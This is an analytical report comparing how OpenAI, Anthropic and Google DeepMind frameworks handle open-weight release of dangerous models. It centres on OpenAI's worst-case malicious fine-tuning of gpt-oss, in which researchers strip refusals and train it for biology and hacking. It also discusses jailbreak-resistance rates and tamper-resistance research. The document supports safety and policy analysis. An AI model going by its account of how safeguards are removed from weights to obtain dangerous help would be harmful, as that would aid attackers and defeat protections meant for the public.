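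A company can avoid this result by limiting the duty to weights it keeps private, as the Seoul commitments appear to do. Without such a limit, the company can still interpret the duty by its purpose. Theft is dangerous mainly because a thief can strip out the safeguards, which anyone who downloads published weights can also do. If Heron would pass the deployment test even after an attacker retrained it, a thief could not do unacceptable harm with it either, so guarding the weights would serve no further safety purpose. If Heron would fail, the deployment test already rules out publication.

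On this reading, the security duty adds nothing to a well-designed deployment test, but only if the framework has a deployment test for the danger in question. OpenAI's framework has no such test for one category of danger.

### OpenAI's High threshold

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own development. It addresses harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model is High if it significantly increases an existing risk of such harm, and Critical if it creates a new kind of threat. Heron would be High, because it gives a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known biological threat than the tools available in 2021.

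Before deploying a model that is High in biology or hacking, OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It accepts three kinds of argument that they do, separately or in combination:

- Robustness: users cannot get the dangerous help out of the model.
- Usage monitoring: the company can stop or catch misuse before it does too much harm.
- Trust-based access: the people who get the model will not misuse it.

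Once anyone can download the weights, the developer can't monitor use or restrict access to trusted users, which leaves robustness. OpenAI's listed ways to achieve it include filtering the training data and "unlearning", the removal of specific knowledge from a trained model. Both affect the weights themselves, so OpenAI's wording still allows for open release. Qualifying would be difficult, because the safeguards would have to withstand an attacker who retrains the model, or the developer would have to remove the dangerous ability so thoroughly that the model may no longer meet OpenAI's High capability threshold.

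OpenAI's framework says testers should fine-tune a model "if the weights will be released", to measure what an attacker could get from it. It also lists releasing an existing model's weights as a change that can make earlier assessments out of date, so clearing a model for use through an API does not clear its weights for release. Neither passage shows that OpenAI would consider releasing the weights of a model with High capability, because it would need the same tests to establish that a model was below High.

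The third mention is in OpenAI's table of possible safeguards for High models, which includes "releasing weights" among the forms of access that OpenAI might vary between recipients. OpenAI therefore seems willing in principle to give a High model's weights to people it trusts, much like the verified downloads that Özcan and colleagues propose. An approved laboratory might get Heron this way, but the public would not.

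OpenAI's security rules are harder to reconcile with publication. For High models, OpenAI requires layered defences, constant monitoring and "strictly limited" access, with no exception for weights it has decided to publish. If these rules still apply after release, they formally bar publication. But elsewhere OpenAI says High models need security controls "as they are developed", which suggests that the duty could end at publication. The appendix links the same controls to the risks of deployment, which suggests the opposite. The idea of giving weights to trusted recipients at least rules out the strictest reading, under which the weights could never leave OpenAI's custody.

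OpenAI's framework does not settle whether its security duty ends when a model's weights are published. This matters most for self-improvement, because OpenAI requires security controls but no safeguards against misuse for a model that is High in this category. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the second version, reads the requirement the same way. Suppose OpenAI trains a model that is as useful to each of its researchers as a mid-career engineer, but is harmless in biology and hacking. OpenAI could publish the weights without adding any safeguards if the security duty ends at publication, but could not publish them at all if the duty continues.

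OpenAI also has no separate exception process for open weights. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends whether to deploy a model, and the company's leadership decides and may accept any remaining risk. A board committee can review that decision, and the full board can reverse it. OpenAI may relax its requirements in some cases when another developer has released a comparable model without similar safeguards.

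A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers legal duties, including those under the EU AI Act. OpenAI says it will keep using the Preparedness Framework to define its own approach to the most serious risks.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

The 2025 framework is stricter about Critical models. It requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. Until then, the rule bars any release, hosted or open-weight.

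OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reported preliminary evidence that the company's forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for hacking. OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks and planned to revise the framework. Its *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) concluded that Astra was Critical. In expert tests, the model had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer when the browser opened a file.

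Two days later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable broadly deployed model to date, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI says it held back parts of Astra's development and release over several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards, and then judged them sufficient. The highest threshold therefore delayed the hosted version but did not prevent its release.

Most of those safeguards would not apply to a downloaded copy of Astra. OpenAI relies on separate programs that detect abuse, stricter treatment of suspicious accounts, monitoring that can stop a task, and limited access to the most advanced hacking abilities. If it published Astra's weights, only the model's trained refusals would remain. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more reliably, and it declined 91.5% of requests in a set of tests designed to get round its refusals on hacking, compared with 59% for the earlier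 GPT-5.6 Sol. However, those tests did not involve retraining the model.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's general approach as model alignment, sandboxing (running a model in a closed-off environment), blocking safeguards and monitoring. Of these, only alignment is a property of the weights, and further training can change it.

In February 2026, OpenAI deployed the first model that it treated as reaching its High threshold for hacking. It says it has strengthened its hacking safeguards with each launch since, which suggests that its leading models have stayed at or above that threshold. Its open-weight model gpt-oss came out before all of these models and went through a different assessment.

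### Anthropic's company plan

Anthropic has made its policy less binding since 2023. As recently as May 2025, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, separates what the company plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow the industry recommendations unilaterally, because if careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. The company plan is therefore the main guide to what would stop Anthropic from publishing a model.

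Heron fits Anthropic's first biological threshold well. The threshold covers AI that significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. For such models, Anthropic plans to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections, which include programs that screen requests and answers, controls on which trusted users can bypass the screening, rewards for people who report weaknesses, and security controls.

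Anthropic could not make people who download Heron run the screening programs, so publishing the weights would break the current plan. But Anthropic says the details may change as long as its measures remain at least as robust, so it could replace the screening with an equally effective safeguard inside the weights, if one existed. The plan is therefore a practical bar to release, though it is closer to a formal bar than OpenAI's deployment test is, because it starts from a list of measures designed for a hosted service.

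Anthropic's policy never mentions open-weight release. In its industry recommendations, Anthropic says a developer should make a strong argument that small groups will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe through their use of "product surfaces or via theft of model weights". Someone who downloads published weights has not stolen them, and running a model on one's own computer is arguably not using a product surface. Read literally, the recommendation would count the harm from a stolen copy of Heron but not from a downloaded one. Anthropic is very unlikely to have meant that. It seems to have assumed that a developer of dangerous models would keep the weights private.

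The history of the security rules supports a stricter reading. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded some sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. It reasoned that the biological danger came from large numbers of people having an unguarded model, and that a widely usable jailbreak (a way of getting past the safeguards) was more likely to cause this than theft. A thief might keep the weights private or share them with only a few people. A public release gives everyone the weights, and once someone has removed the safeguards and reposted the model, large numbers of people can have an unguarded copy. Anthropic's reason for tolerating a small risk of theft is therefore also a reason not to publish the weights.

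For more dangerous abilities, Anthropic recommends much stronger security. If AI could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons, or fully automate the work of leading research teams, Anthropic thinks developers would probably need protection roughly at Security Level 4. This level is from a scale for protecting model weights by the research organisation RAND, and Anthropic says it should make even well-resourced attackers unlikely to succeed. Anthropic does not commit to reaching it unilaterally.

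Anthropic has no exception process for open weights, but it could defend an open release in one of its Risk Reports. It publishes these every three to six months and must explain in them whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. If the release conflicted with the policy, Anthropic could also amend the policy with the board's approval, after consulting its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

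The policy does not list which Claude models have crossed each threshold, because Anthropic discusses individual models in its Risk Reports and launch documents. In February 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its previous threshold for automated AI research, but said that a crossing was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. The finding does not cover biology or the models Anthropic released later that year. Anthropic sells Claude as a closed model, so the thresholds do not appear to be holding back a planned open release.

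### Google DeepMind's exception

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026; version 3.1, 17 April) deals with open release more directly. Google calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. A model reaches the one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if its help to attackers with low to medium resources would lead to additional expected harm on a severe scale. Google has also introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which cover less severe but still significant harm and so may apply to weaker models.

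Before Google externally releases a model that reaches a misuse threshold, deployment safeguards must reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. Google must also either apply the recommended level of security, judge that its existing security is adequate, or find that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks".

Under that last option, a duty to prevent theft need not stop Google from publishing a model. OpenAI and Anthropic leave open whether such a duty would stop them. The option replaces only the security condition, so Google could publish Heron without meeting its recommended Security Level 2+, which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals to a basic RAND level. Google would still have to show that the deployment safeguards were good enough. For a model at a Critical Capability Level, it would also have to support this with a safety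 case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable.

Google DeepMind recognises how hard that would be. It warns that releasing weights may let people remove any safeguards trained into the model or deployed with it, and it tells assessors to consider how likely this is. The safeguards it lists include account moderation, user verification and repairing weaknesses as people find them, none of which Google could apply to someone running a downloaded copy. The exception therefore lifts the formal bar on release, but the difficulty of keeping safeguards in place remains a practical barrier.

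It is less clear whether the benefits of openness could also justify weak deployment safeguards. Google DeepMind's list of factors for judging the remaining risk includes the safeguards on comparable public models but not benefits. However, Google DeepMind also states in a general note that safeguards should be proportionate to a model's risk, "balancing safety with innovation". An assessor who relied on that note could approve an open release that an assessor using only the list would reject.

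The exception also has no upper limit. Google's highest threshold is for a model that can fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI. Google recommends Security Level 4 for such a model and warns that unrestricted access could be catastrophic. The exception still applies, so a large enough benefit could in principle outweigh that risk. It is hard to think of one that would, but Google would decide. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the new version, considers it an improvement but criticises its reliance on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. That criticism is especially relevant here because Google does not explain how it would weigh the benefits or what evidence it would need.

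The exception is easier to justify for hacking than for biology. Google recommends the same security level for both, but for different reasons. It thinks automated defences and social adaptation could limit the damage if someone stole a model with dangerous hacking abilities, but that defences against some biological and similar threats are hard to build. An open release that helped defenders repair software might therefore have benefits to weigh against its risks. Heron's help with pathogens has no comparable defensive use.

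### The three frameworks compared

The results below assume that current safeguards inside the weights cannot withstand retraining.

| Framework and threshold | Safeguards required | Mention of open weights | Result for open release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: High in biology, chemistry or hacking | Sufficient safeguards against misuse, plus security controls | Testers should fine-tune the model first; releasing weights can require a new assessment | Practical bar, or formal bar if the security duty continues after release |
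| OpenAI: High in self-improvement | Security controls | Same as above | Undecided: formal bar if the duty continues, neither if it ends |
| OpenAI: Critical | No further development until OpenAI has specified Critical safeguards, which it needs during development and before release | Same as above | Formal bar on every kind of release until then; afterwards as for High in biology |
| Anthropic: help with known chemical or biological weapons | Protections at least as robust as ASL-3 | None | Practical bar |
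| Google DeepMind: Critical Capability Levels | Acceptable remaining risk, supported by a safety case, plus adequate security | Benefits of open release can replace the security condition | Practical bar |

Each result could change even if the thresholds stayed the same. OpenAI could remove the uncertainty by stating that its security controls apply only to weights it has not chosen to publish. Heron would still not pass the deployment test, but researchers would know which problem they need to solve.

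### Gemma

Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* describes the fourth generation of Google's open models as able to handle text and images, and lists the licence as Apache 2.0. Meta used the same permissive licence for Muse Glimmer. The Gemma 4 family ranges from small versions that run offline on phones to models with 12, 26 and 31 billion parameters for developers' own computers, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4*.

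These models are much easier to retrain than Muse Spark Open. By the earlier rule of about 16 bytes per parameter, retraining every parameter of the largest Gemma 4 model, which has 31 billion, would take about half a terabyte of memory, compared with 13 terabytes for Meta's model. Google's *Gemma 4* describes this version as a strong foundation for fine-tuning. Google could not reasonably argue that few people could alter it.

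Google also publishes the models in pre-trained form, before they are trained to follow instructions. Developers usually teach refusals during that later training, and Google lists such safety training among its deployment safeguards. Anyone who wants a version with few refusals may therefore not have to remove them. If a pre-trained Gemma model had reached a misuse threshold, it is hard to see which deployment safeguards could have made the remaining risk acceptable. Google therefore probably considered the models below its thresholds when it released them.

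In its framework, Google DeepMind commits to a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model. For models behind the frontier, it says only that it may make a simpler comparison to decide whether they need one. Google advertises the larger Gemma 4 models as having "frontier intelligence", but it also calls the family the most capable "byte for byte", meaning for its size. A model can be excellent for its size and still be well behind the closed Gemini models. The release rules do not name Gemma, so it is unclear which provision applies to it.

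A finding that Gemma was below the thresholds would also depend on how Google tested it. Google DeepMind describes capability tests that may give a model additional software, more computing power while it answers, and "other augmentations". Unlike OpenAI and Meta, it does not specifically call for fine-tuning a model on dangerous material before releasing the weights. A Gemma model could therefore stay below a threshold in Google's tests but cross it after an outsider fine-tunes it. Small models have less ability for such fine-tuning to bring out, but Google would have to do the fine-tuning to know how much.

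## OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning tests of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss on 5 August 2025, its researchers did this kind of fine-tuning themselves. They trained the model, as an attacker might, to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. OpenAI judged that even this version was below its High threshold, and released the original model. This is the clearest case so far of a developer applying a capability threshold to an open-weight model.

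### The release and the two questions

gpt-oss comes in two sizes, with about 117 billion and 21 billion parameters. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger one runs on a single graphics chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller on a machine with 16. Both have the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models* reports that in July Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, still thought the models needed more safety tests.

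Developers had usually assessed open models by measuring how often they refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object that this tests the model as released, even though an attacker can modify it before using it. They developed an alternative at OpenAI called malicious fine-tuning (MFT), in which the developer retrains its own model for harm and then measures what the retrained model can do.

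OpenAI asked whether an attacker could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b, the larger model, to reach High capability in biology and chemistry, or in hacking. It also asked whether releasing the model would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

Only the question about fine-tuning concerns the High threshold. If an attacker could have reached High by fine-tuning gpt-oss, OpenAI would have needed safeguards that work on a downloaded model. The framework did not require OpenAI to ask about other open models if gpt-oss was below High, but OpenAI asked anyway because it could not effectively intervene after the release.

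The researchers did not fine-tune gpt-oss for self-improvement, the third category in OpenAI's framework. They thought the model was far from the High threshold in that category and that a little more training would not change this, since its training had already included many software and research tasks.

### How OpenAI played the attacker

The imagined attacker is technically skilled, has good training software, can collect specialist data and can spend at least a million dollars on computing time, but cannot build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

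That budget would let the attacker spend a large fraction of the original computing cost on retraining. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, which would cost $4.2 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The 1% limit in Anthropic's 2023 policy would have allowed only about $42,000.

Wallace and colleagues mostly used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever scored well. They first rewarded answers that complied with unsafe requests. The refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and with light tuning the model kept its performance on general tests such as GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

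For biology, OpenAI trained the model to search the web as it reasoned, because it had found that browsing raises scores on biological risk tests. It also trained the model on biology questions, material prepared with outside experts, and laboratory procedures into which another model had inserted errors. A novice would probably lack the expertise to assemble some of this data, so the result likely overstates what a novice could achieve alone.

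For hacking, the researchers used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are puzzles solved by breaking into a program or system to find hidden text. The model worked in an isolated coding environment with security tools and web access, but the researchers blocked websites that contained solutions. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

OpenAI described these methods only in outline and did not release the retrained models.

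### Why o3 was the yardstick

OpenAI has not published a score at which a model becomes High. It relied instead on a comparison with o3, a closed model that it had already assessed and placed below High. The argument is short:

*retrained gpt-oss ≤ o3 < High.*

If both steps are right, gpt-oss is below High, and OpenAI can conclude this without knowing exactly where the threshold is. In biology, OpenAI had treated ChatGPT Agent, released in July 2025, as High, so by its own judgement the threshold was somewhere between o3 and ChatGPT Agent.

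The researchers made the comparison hard for gpt-oss to pass. In biology, they compared gpt-oss at its most dangerous with a version of o3 that could browse and no longer refused, but hadn't received the extra biology training. In hacking, they used the ordinary o3, which refused only 0.7% of the time.

But the first step of the argument holds only if the tests cover the abilities that qualify a model as High, and the second step holds only if OpenAI rated o3 correctly. OpenAI could not check that rating by fine-tuning gpt-oss.

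### Results in biology

OpenAI used four main biology tests. Papernotes' summary of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* gives the scores from the paper's charts. The expert scores come from OpenAI.

| Test (% score) | gpt-oss as released | Refusals removed | Plus browsing and biology training | o3 | Best other open model | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge (multiple choice) | 68.0 | 67.0 | 75.7 | 76.9 | 74.6 (Kimi K2) | 63 or 80 |
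| Long-form questions on biological threats | 0.0 | 62.5 | 71.5 | 72.0 | 76.8 (Qwen3 Thinking) | About 20 |
| ProtocolQA: errors in published lab procedures | 26.5 | 22.5 | 28.2 | 39.2 | 23.8 (DeepSeek R1-0528) | 54 |
| TroubleshootingBench: errors in unpublished lab procedures | 23.0 | 23.7 | 25.7 | 32.2 | 18.4 (DeepSeek R1-0528) | 36.4 |

The tacit knowledge test covers things that people usually learn from colleagues or by working in a laboratory. Retrained gpt-oss and o3 scored about the same. The text of the paper puts gpt-oss one point ahead, while the chart scores and the model card put o3 ahead. Both models scored between OpenAI's two expert figures, which are 63% for an expert at the 80th percentile and 80% for the answers that experts most often chose.

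The results on the long-form questions show why OpenAI did not rely on refusals. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, so it would have appeared harmless in an ordinary safety test. Once the researchers removed the refusals, it scored 62.5%, about three times the expert estimate. The full training raised its score to o3's level, and the other open models scored about the same, within the margin of error.

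On ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can work out why a laboratory procedure failed, gpt-oss scored 11 points below o3 and 26 below the experts. The researchers had trained it to find errors in such procedures because early experiments showed this was its weakest area.

For TroubleshootingBench, scientists with doctorates wrote down procedures they had used themselves and that were not available online, so a model could not have memorised the answers. Retrained gpt-oss again trailed o3, but both it and the released version clearly beat the other open models.

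Most of the improvement came from removing refusals and adding browsing. Adding training on biology data raised scores by only 0.3 points on tacit knowledge, 4.6 on the long-form questions, 2.6 on ProtocolQA and 1.1 on TroubleshootingBench. Running the model many times and taking its most common answer did not help either.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the retrained versions of gpt-oss did about as well as o3, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. These results support OpenAI's argument less than its internal results do, because they don't show gpt-oss scoring below o3. SecureBio also gave the models longer design tasks and questioned them by hand. OpenAI reports that, across all of this work, SecureBio found gpt-oss less reliable than o3 and its answers shallower.

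One of OpenAI's safeguards, limiting the biology in gpt-oss's training data, seems to have achieved little. OpenAI filtered out hazardous biology and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets, yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data the company had not cut this way. Wallace and colleagues suggest one upside, that an attacker may not gain much quickly by training gpt-oss on more biology text.

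OpenAI concluded that the release would not advance open models, because on most tests another open model came close to gpt-oss. The comparison was cautious, since the researchers had retrained gpt-oss for harm but not the other open models. The conclusion depended partly on timing, because Kimi K2 came out while the tests were under way. Retrained gpt-oss beat DeepSeek R1-0528, the main comparison at first, by 7 points on tacit knowledge, but it led Kimi K2 by only about one point. On TroubleshootingBench, gpt-oss still led the open models by 7 points.

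### Results in hacking

Retraining made much less difference in hacking. On the professional capture-the-flag challenges, the retrained model scored 3 percentage points below o3, and its gain over the original gpt-oss was within the margin of error.

The researchers also tested models on five simulated networks, where a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack. Every model scored 0% without help. The paper implies that hints sometimes led to success, but the model card reports that no model solved any scenario even with hints.

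The original gpt-oss never refused the hacking tasks, so fine-tuning had no refusals to remove. Browsing helped little because the model did not try to browse 74% of the time. It failed mostly for general reasons, such as managing its time badly, misusing tools and giving up too early. OpenAI had already trained it extensively in these skills, so an attacker had less to add.

The researchers then tried training gpt-oss on successful solutions by a precursor of o3, and letting it choose among several possible next steps. No such method added more than 4 points. They also estimated what an attacker could gain by simply trying again. They modelled the chance of solving a challenge within *k* attempts as

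*P(k) = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α),*

where *p* is the chance of success on one attempt and *α* allows for repeated attempts failing in the same way. With an invented *p* of 20% and fully independent attempts (*α* = 1), seven attempts would be enough to pass 75%. The fitted curve needed 367 to reach 75%, because a model that misunderstands a problem once tends to misunderstand it again. An attacker could afford that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but would risk discovery when attacking a live system.

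### METR's review

OpenAI invited METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to criticise its method. METR saw an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of the tests. The results in this material were for o4-mini, on which OpenAI had first tried the method. OpenAI ran the gpt-oss experiments afterwards, taking the reviewers' advice into account.

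OpenAI limited the review to recommendations about catastrophic risk that it could carry out within 14 working days. METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. METR considers that OpenAI fully carried out five of those six. OpenAI corrected a version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated performance and reran every model on it. It added the training data on faulty laboratory procedures, defined the imagined attacker's resources, and separated failures caused by refusal from those caused by lack of ability. It also published a chart of how performance changed when the model used more computing power to answer.

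METR's remaining urgent request was for clear criteria for calling a model High. OpenAI replied that it makes a "holistic" judgement based on test results, threat models, safeguards and other evidence. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not disclose them or explain how it had set them.

This omission matters because o3, though rated below High, was near the threshold, according to METR. It had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA. Another reviewer urgently recommended dropping ProtocolQA from the criteria because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI declined, saying that the test measured something the others missed. If OpenAI had agreed, o3 would have beaten the experts on every remaining test in the original set and fallen short only on the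 new TroubleshootingBench. Outsiders do not know how much weight OpenAI gave to either test.

METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release gpt-oss, how capable the model was overall, or whether OpenAI's reasons for its thresholds were sound. OpenAI also did not ask METR to consider attackers with more resources than the one assumed in the tests. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains gpt-oss for legitimate work and publishes the new weights, which someone who intends harm then develops further.

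METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account. METR says these conditions did not alter its conclusions. At OpenAI's request, it did remove a passage comparing the criteria for High capability in the draft and published versions of the paper.

### The other reviewers and the decision

OpenAI says its reviewers made 22 recommendations and that it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as urgent. The three urgent recommendations it turned down included dropping ProtocolQA and letting the model make several attempts in every test and keeping the best. OpenAI had already tried the latter in some tests and expected little further benefit from extending it to the rest.

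The other was to estimate what an attacker could do with a closed model and gpt-oss together, using gpt-oss only where the closed model refused to answer. OpenAI replied that this would reveal little because closed models already answered nearly all of its test questions. This is true of the tests it used, most of which were harmless stand-ins for dangerous work. But a closed model would refuse more often in a real attack, and an open model would help the attacker get around those refusals, so the reviewer's question remains open.

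OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group then reviewed the evidence and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High capability in either biology and chemistry or hacking, even after thorough fine-tuning with OpenAI's own training system.

### Doubts about the rating

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research, accepted most of the evidence but did not think the tests ruled out High capability in biology. In *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results for the new OpenAI open-weight model (GPT-oss-120b)*, Greenblatt (2025) put the chance that gpt-oss would in retrospect count as High in biology at about 25%, compared with 35% for o3. He found the choice of reviewers reasonable and thought OpenAI had made a decent effort to bring out the model's abilities.

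Suppose gpt-oss could be High only if o3 was too. Greenblatt's two figures then imply a 71% chance (0.25 ÷ 0.35) that gpt-oss was High if OpenAI misjudged o3, and no chance if OpenAI was right. On this reading, all his doubt about gpt-oss comes from doubt about o3's rating, and no amount of further fine-tuning of gpt-oss would have settled it.

Greenblatt nevertheless tentatively supported the release. He guessed that it would cause about 2,000 deaths from bioterrorism in expectation but save more lives in the long run, and he expected it to help safety research at Redwood and elsewhere. A 0.2% chance of an attack that kills a million people would give the same expected toll, so the figure does not imply that a toll near 2,000 is likely. His position shows that someone can doubt that a model is below a threshold and still favour publishing it. OpenAI's framework would have made it harder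 for the company to reason this way, because a High rating would have required safeguards whatever the benefits.

A different criticism is that high scores on biology benchmarks may exaggerate the danger of real attacks. One commenter with laboratory experience replied to Greenblatt that making a weapon requires manual skills that are hard to write down, such as handling samples without contaminating them. Another commenter thought gpt-oss was much weaker than its benchmark scores and invented too many facts to be useful. The model card gives some support for this view, since gpt-oss-120b gave wrong answers 78% of the time on a test of short factual questions without browsing. Greenblatt found the criticism plausible, but added that developers had probably tuned other open models to do well on benchmarks too.

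If these comments are right, gpt-oss is less dangerous than its scores suggest, but the scores could also understate the danger. A patient novice might learn more by asking hundreds of follow-up questions than scores on single questions would predict. A direct test would give some novices a laboratory and a model, give others only the laboratory and the internet, and compare how far they got. OpenAI's comparison with o3 cannot replace such a study because it ranks the two models without measuring how much either one helps a novice.

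### Later attackers

OpenAI tested gpt-oss with 2025 methods, but people will still have the model's weights when better methods exist. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they might have underestimated the model for several reasons. Their training data was fairly small and included no real, previously unknown software flaws. They gave the model simple tools, though other researchers have got better results by dividing work among several agents. An attacker might also restore the biology text that OpenAI had filtered out.

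An attacker would have to improve substantially on OpenAI's results to match the expert scores. After removing the refusals, OpenAI raised the ProtocolQA score by 5.7 points. An attacker would need to add another 25.8 points, about four and a half times as much, to reach the expert score of 54%. On TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI added 2 points, and an attacker would need another 10.7 to reach the expert score. OpenAI has not confirmed that either expert score marks the threshold.

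OpenAI's models have since improved quickly at hacking. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports that their scores on capture-the-flag challenges rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. That gain came from a newer model, so it does not show that anyone could improve gpt-oss as much. But it does suggest that better training could fix the weaknesses that held gpt-oss back, such as poor time management and clumsy use of tools.

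Later attackers will have little reason to use gpt-oss, since someone planning an attack in late 2026 could start from Kimi K3 or another much stronger open model. This makes the original release seem less important, but only because other developers kept publishing open models. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could bring open models to High or Critical capability even if no single release makes a large difference. They therefore advise developers to consider a model's absolute risk as well as the risk it adds beyond existing models.

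### A company judging its own model

OpenAI set the threshold, rated the model that gpt-oss was compared against, ran most of the tests and made the decision. It also wanted to release the model, since Altman had said publicly that the company needed a different open-source strategy. OpenAI therefore had a reason to conclude that the danger was small, whereas critics usually accuse closed developers of exaggerating danger to keep models private.

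OpenAI did more than it had to by giving outsiders details of its training data, changing its experiments in response to criticism and publishing scores that allowed people like Greenblatt to disagree. But outsiders didn't have the criteria for High, so they couldn't check whether the results met them. OpenAI could have answered most of this objection with little effort by publishing the thresholds before running the tests, or at least showing them to METR. METR suggests a similar compromise for developers that need to update their thresholds as new benchmarks appear.

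### Whether other developers could run the test

Few developers have a training system and biology experts like OpenAI's, or a million dollars to spend on attacking their own model. If regulators required the full procedure, small developers might have to stop releasing capable open-weight models, as advocates of open release fear.

A cheaper version of these tests might still be worthwhile. Removing the refusals and adding browsing produced most of the gains in biology, and other researchers had already stripped refusals from many open models. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues offer free software for measuring how much more dangerous a model's capabilities are once its safeguards are removed. They tested Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters and found that this gap widened as the models grew. Small developers mostly publish small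 models, so they would find the smallest gaps.

However, specialist training may have added little to gpt-oss because OpenAI had already given it so much reinforcement learning. An attacker might be able to bring out more capability in a less thoroughly trained model, and the cheap test would miss it. A developer could instead release only models that score well below the threshold, or share the cost of a full test with a public institute.

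Meta has come closest to adopting OpenAI's approach. Its April 2026 framework includes "domain-specific capability training", the same term Wallace and colleagues use for the specialist part of MFT, but Meta has not yet published results in comparable detail.

### What the threshold did and did not decide

OpenAI's threshold did not stop the release of gpt-oss, because the company judged the model to be below it even after accounting for modification by attackers. The release shows that a capability threshold does not bar every useful open-weight model. At release, gpt-oss-120b approached o4-mini on OpenAI's main benchmarks and nearly matched o3 on a test of health conversations.

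Altman called in July for more tests, so the threshold may have affected when OpenAI published the model. It is unknown whether the threshold also affected how capable OpenAI made the model.

The case provides much less evidence about a model above the threshold. OpenAI never had to show that safeguards inside the weights could make such a model safe to publish, and its experiments suggest that they could not have. The researchers removed the refusals almost completely without much damage to the model's abilities, and the data filtering had no obvious effect. If gpt-oss had been as capable as the imaginary Heron, the same experiments would have been strong evidence against releasing it. Wallace and colleagues wrote that even small open models might reach High if progress continued, and that further safe releases would probably need new ways to prevent harmful fine-tuning, as well as stronger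 defences in society.

OpenAI does not appear to have published another general-purpose open-weight model since gpt-oss, or to have repeated the full test. TechInformed reports that OpenAI's later release, gpt-oss-safeguard, is a version of gpt-oss that sorts text according to a safety policy supplied by the developer using it. In *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference*, from August 2026, OpenAI still used gpt-oss-120b to measure its new chip's performance.

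It would be harder for a successor to gpt-oss to pass. In 2025, OpenAI could publish a model slightly weaker than its best closed models and stay below High, because o3 was below High too. It has treated its leading models as High in hacking since February 2026, and in September it rated Astra Critical. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites an average gap of about four months between the best open and closed models. If that gap applied to hacking, open models would have matched OpenAI's February model by about June. The UK AISI's estimate of 4 to 7 months would put the date between June and September. OpenAI could still publish a model well behind the best open models under the same rule. To publish one that matched them, it would probably need safeguards that still work after the kind of retraining it carried out on gpt-oss.

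## Whether safeguards can survive in downloadable weights

Further training can remove a model's trained refusals. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without its guardrails have appeared since its release. A framework may allow a company to publish a dangerous model if the safeguards hold, but that permission is of little use unless some safeguard in the weights can survive retraining. Researchers call this property tamper resistance and have tried to achieve it by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, by training models so that harmful retraining fails, and by confining dangerous knowledge to a part of the network that the developer can remove before release.

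### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

If a model never learned a subject, an attacker has to teach it the subject instead of just undoing its refusal training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how much harder this is. The team, from UK AISI and the research group EleutherAI, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without hazardous biology.

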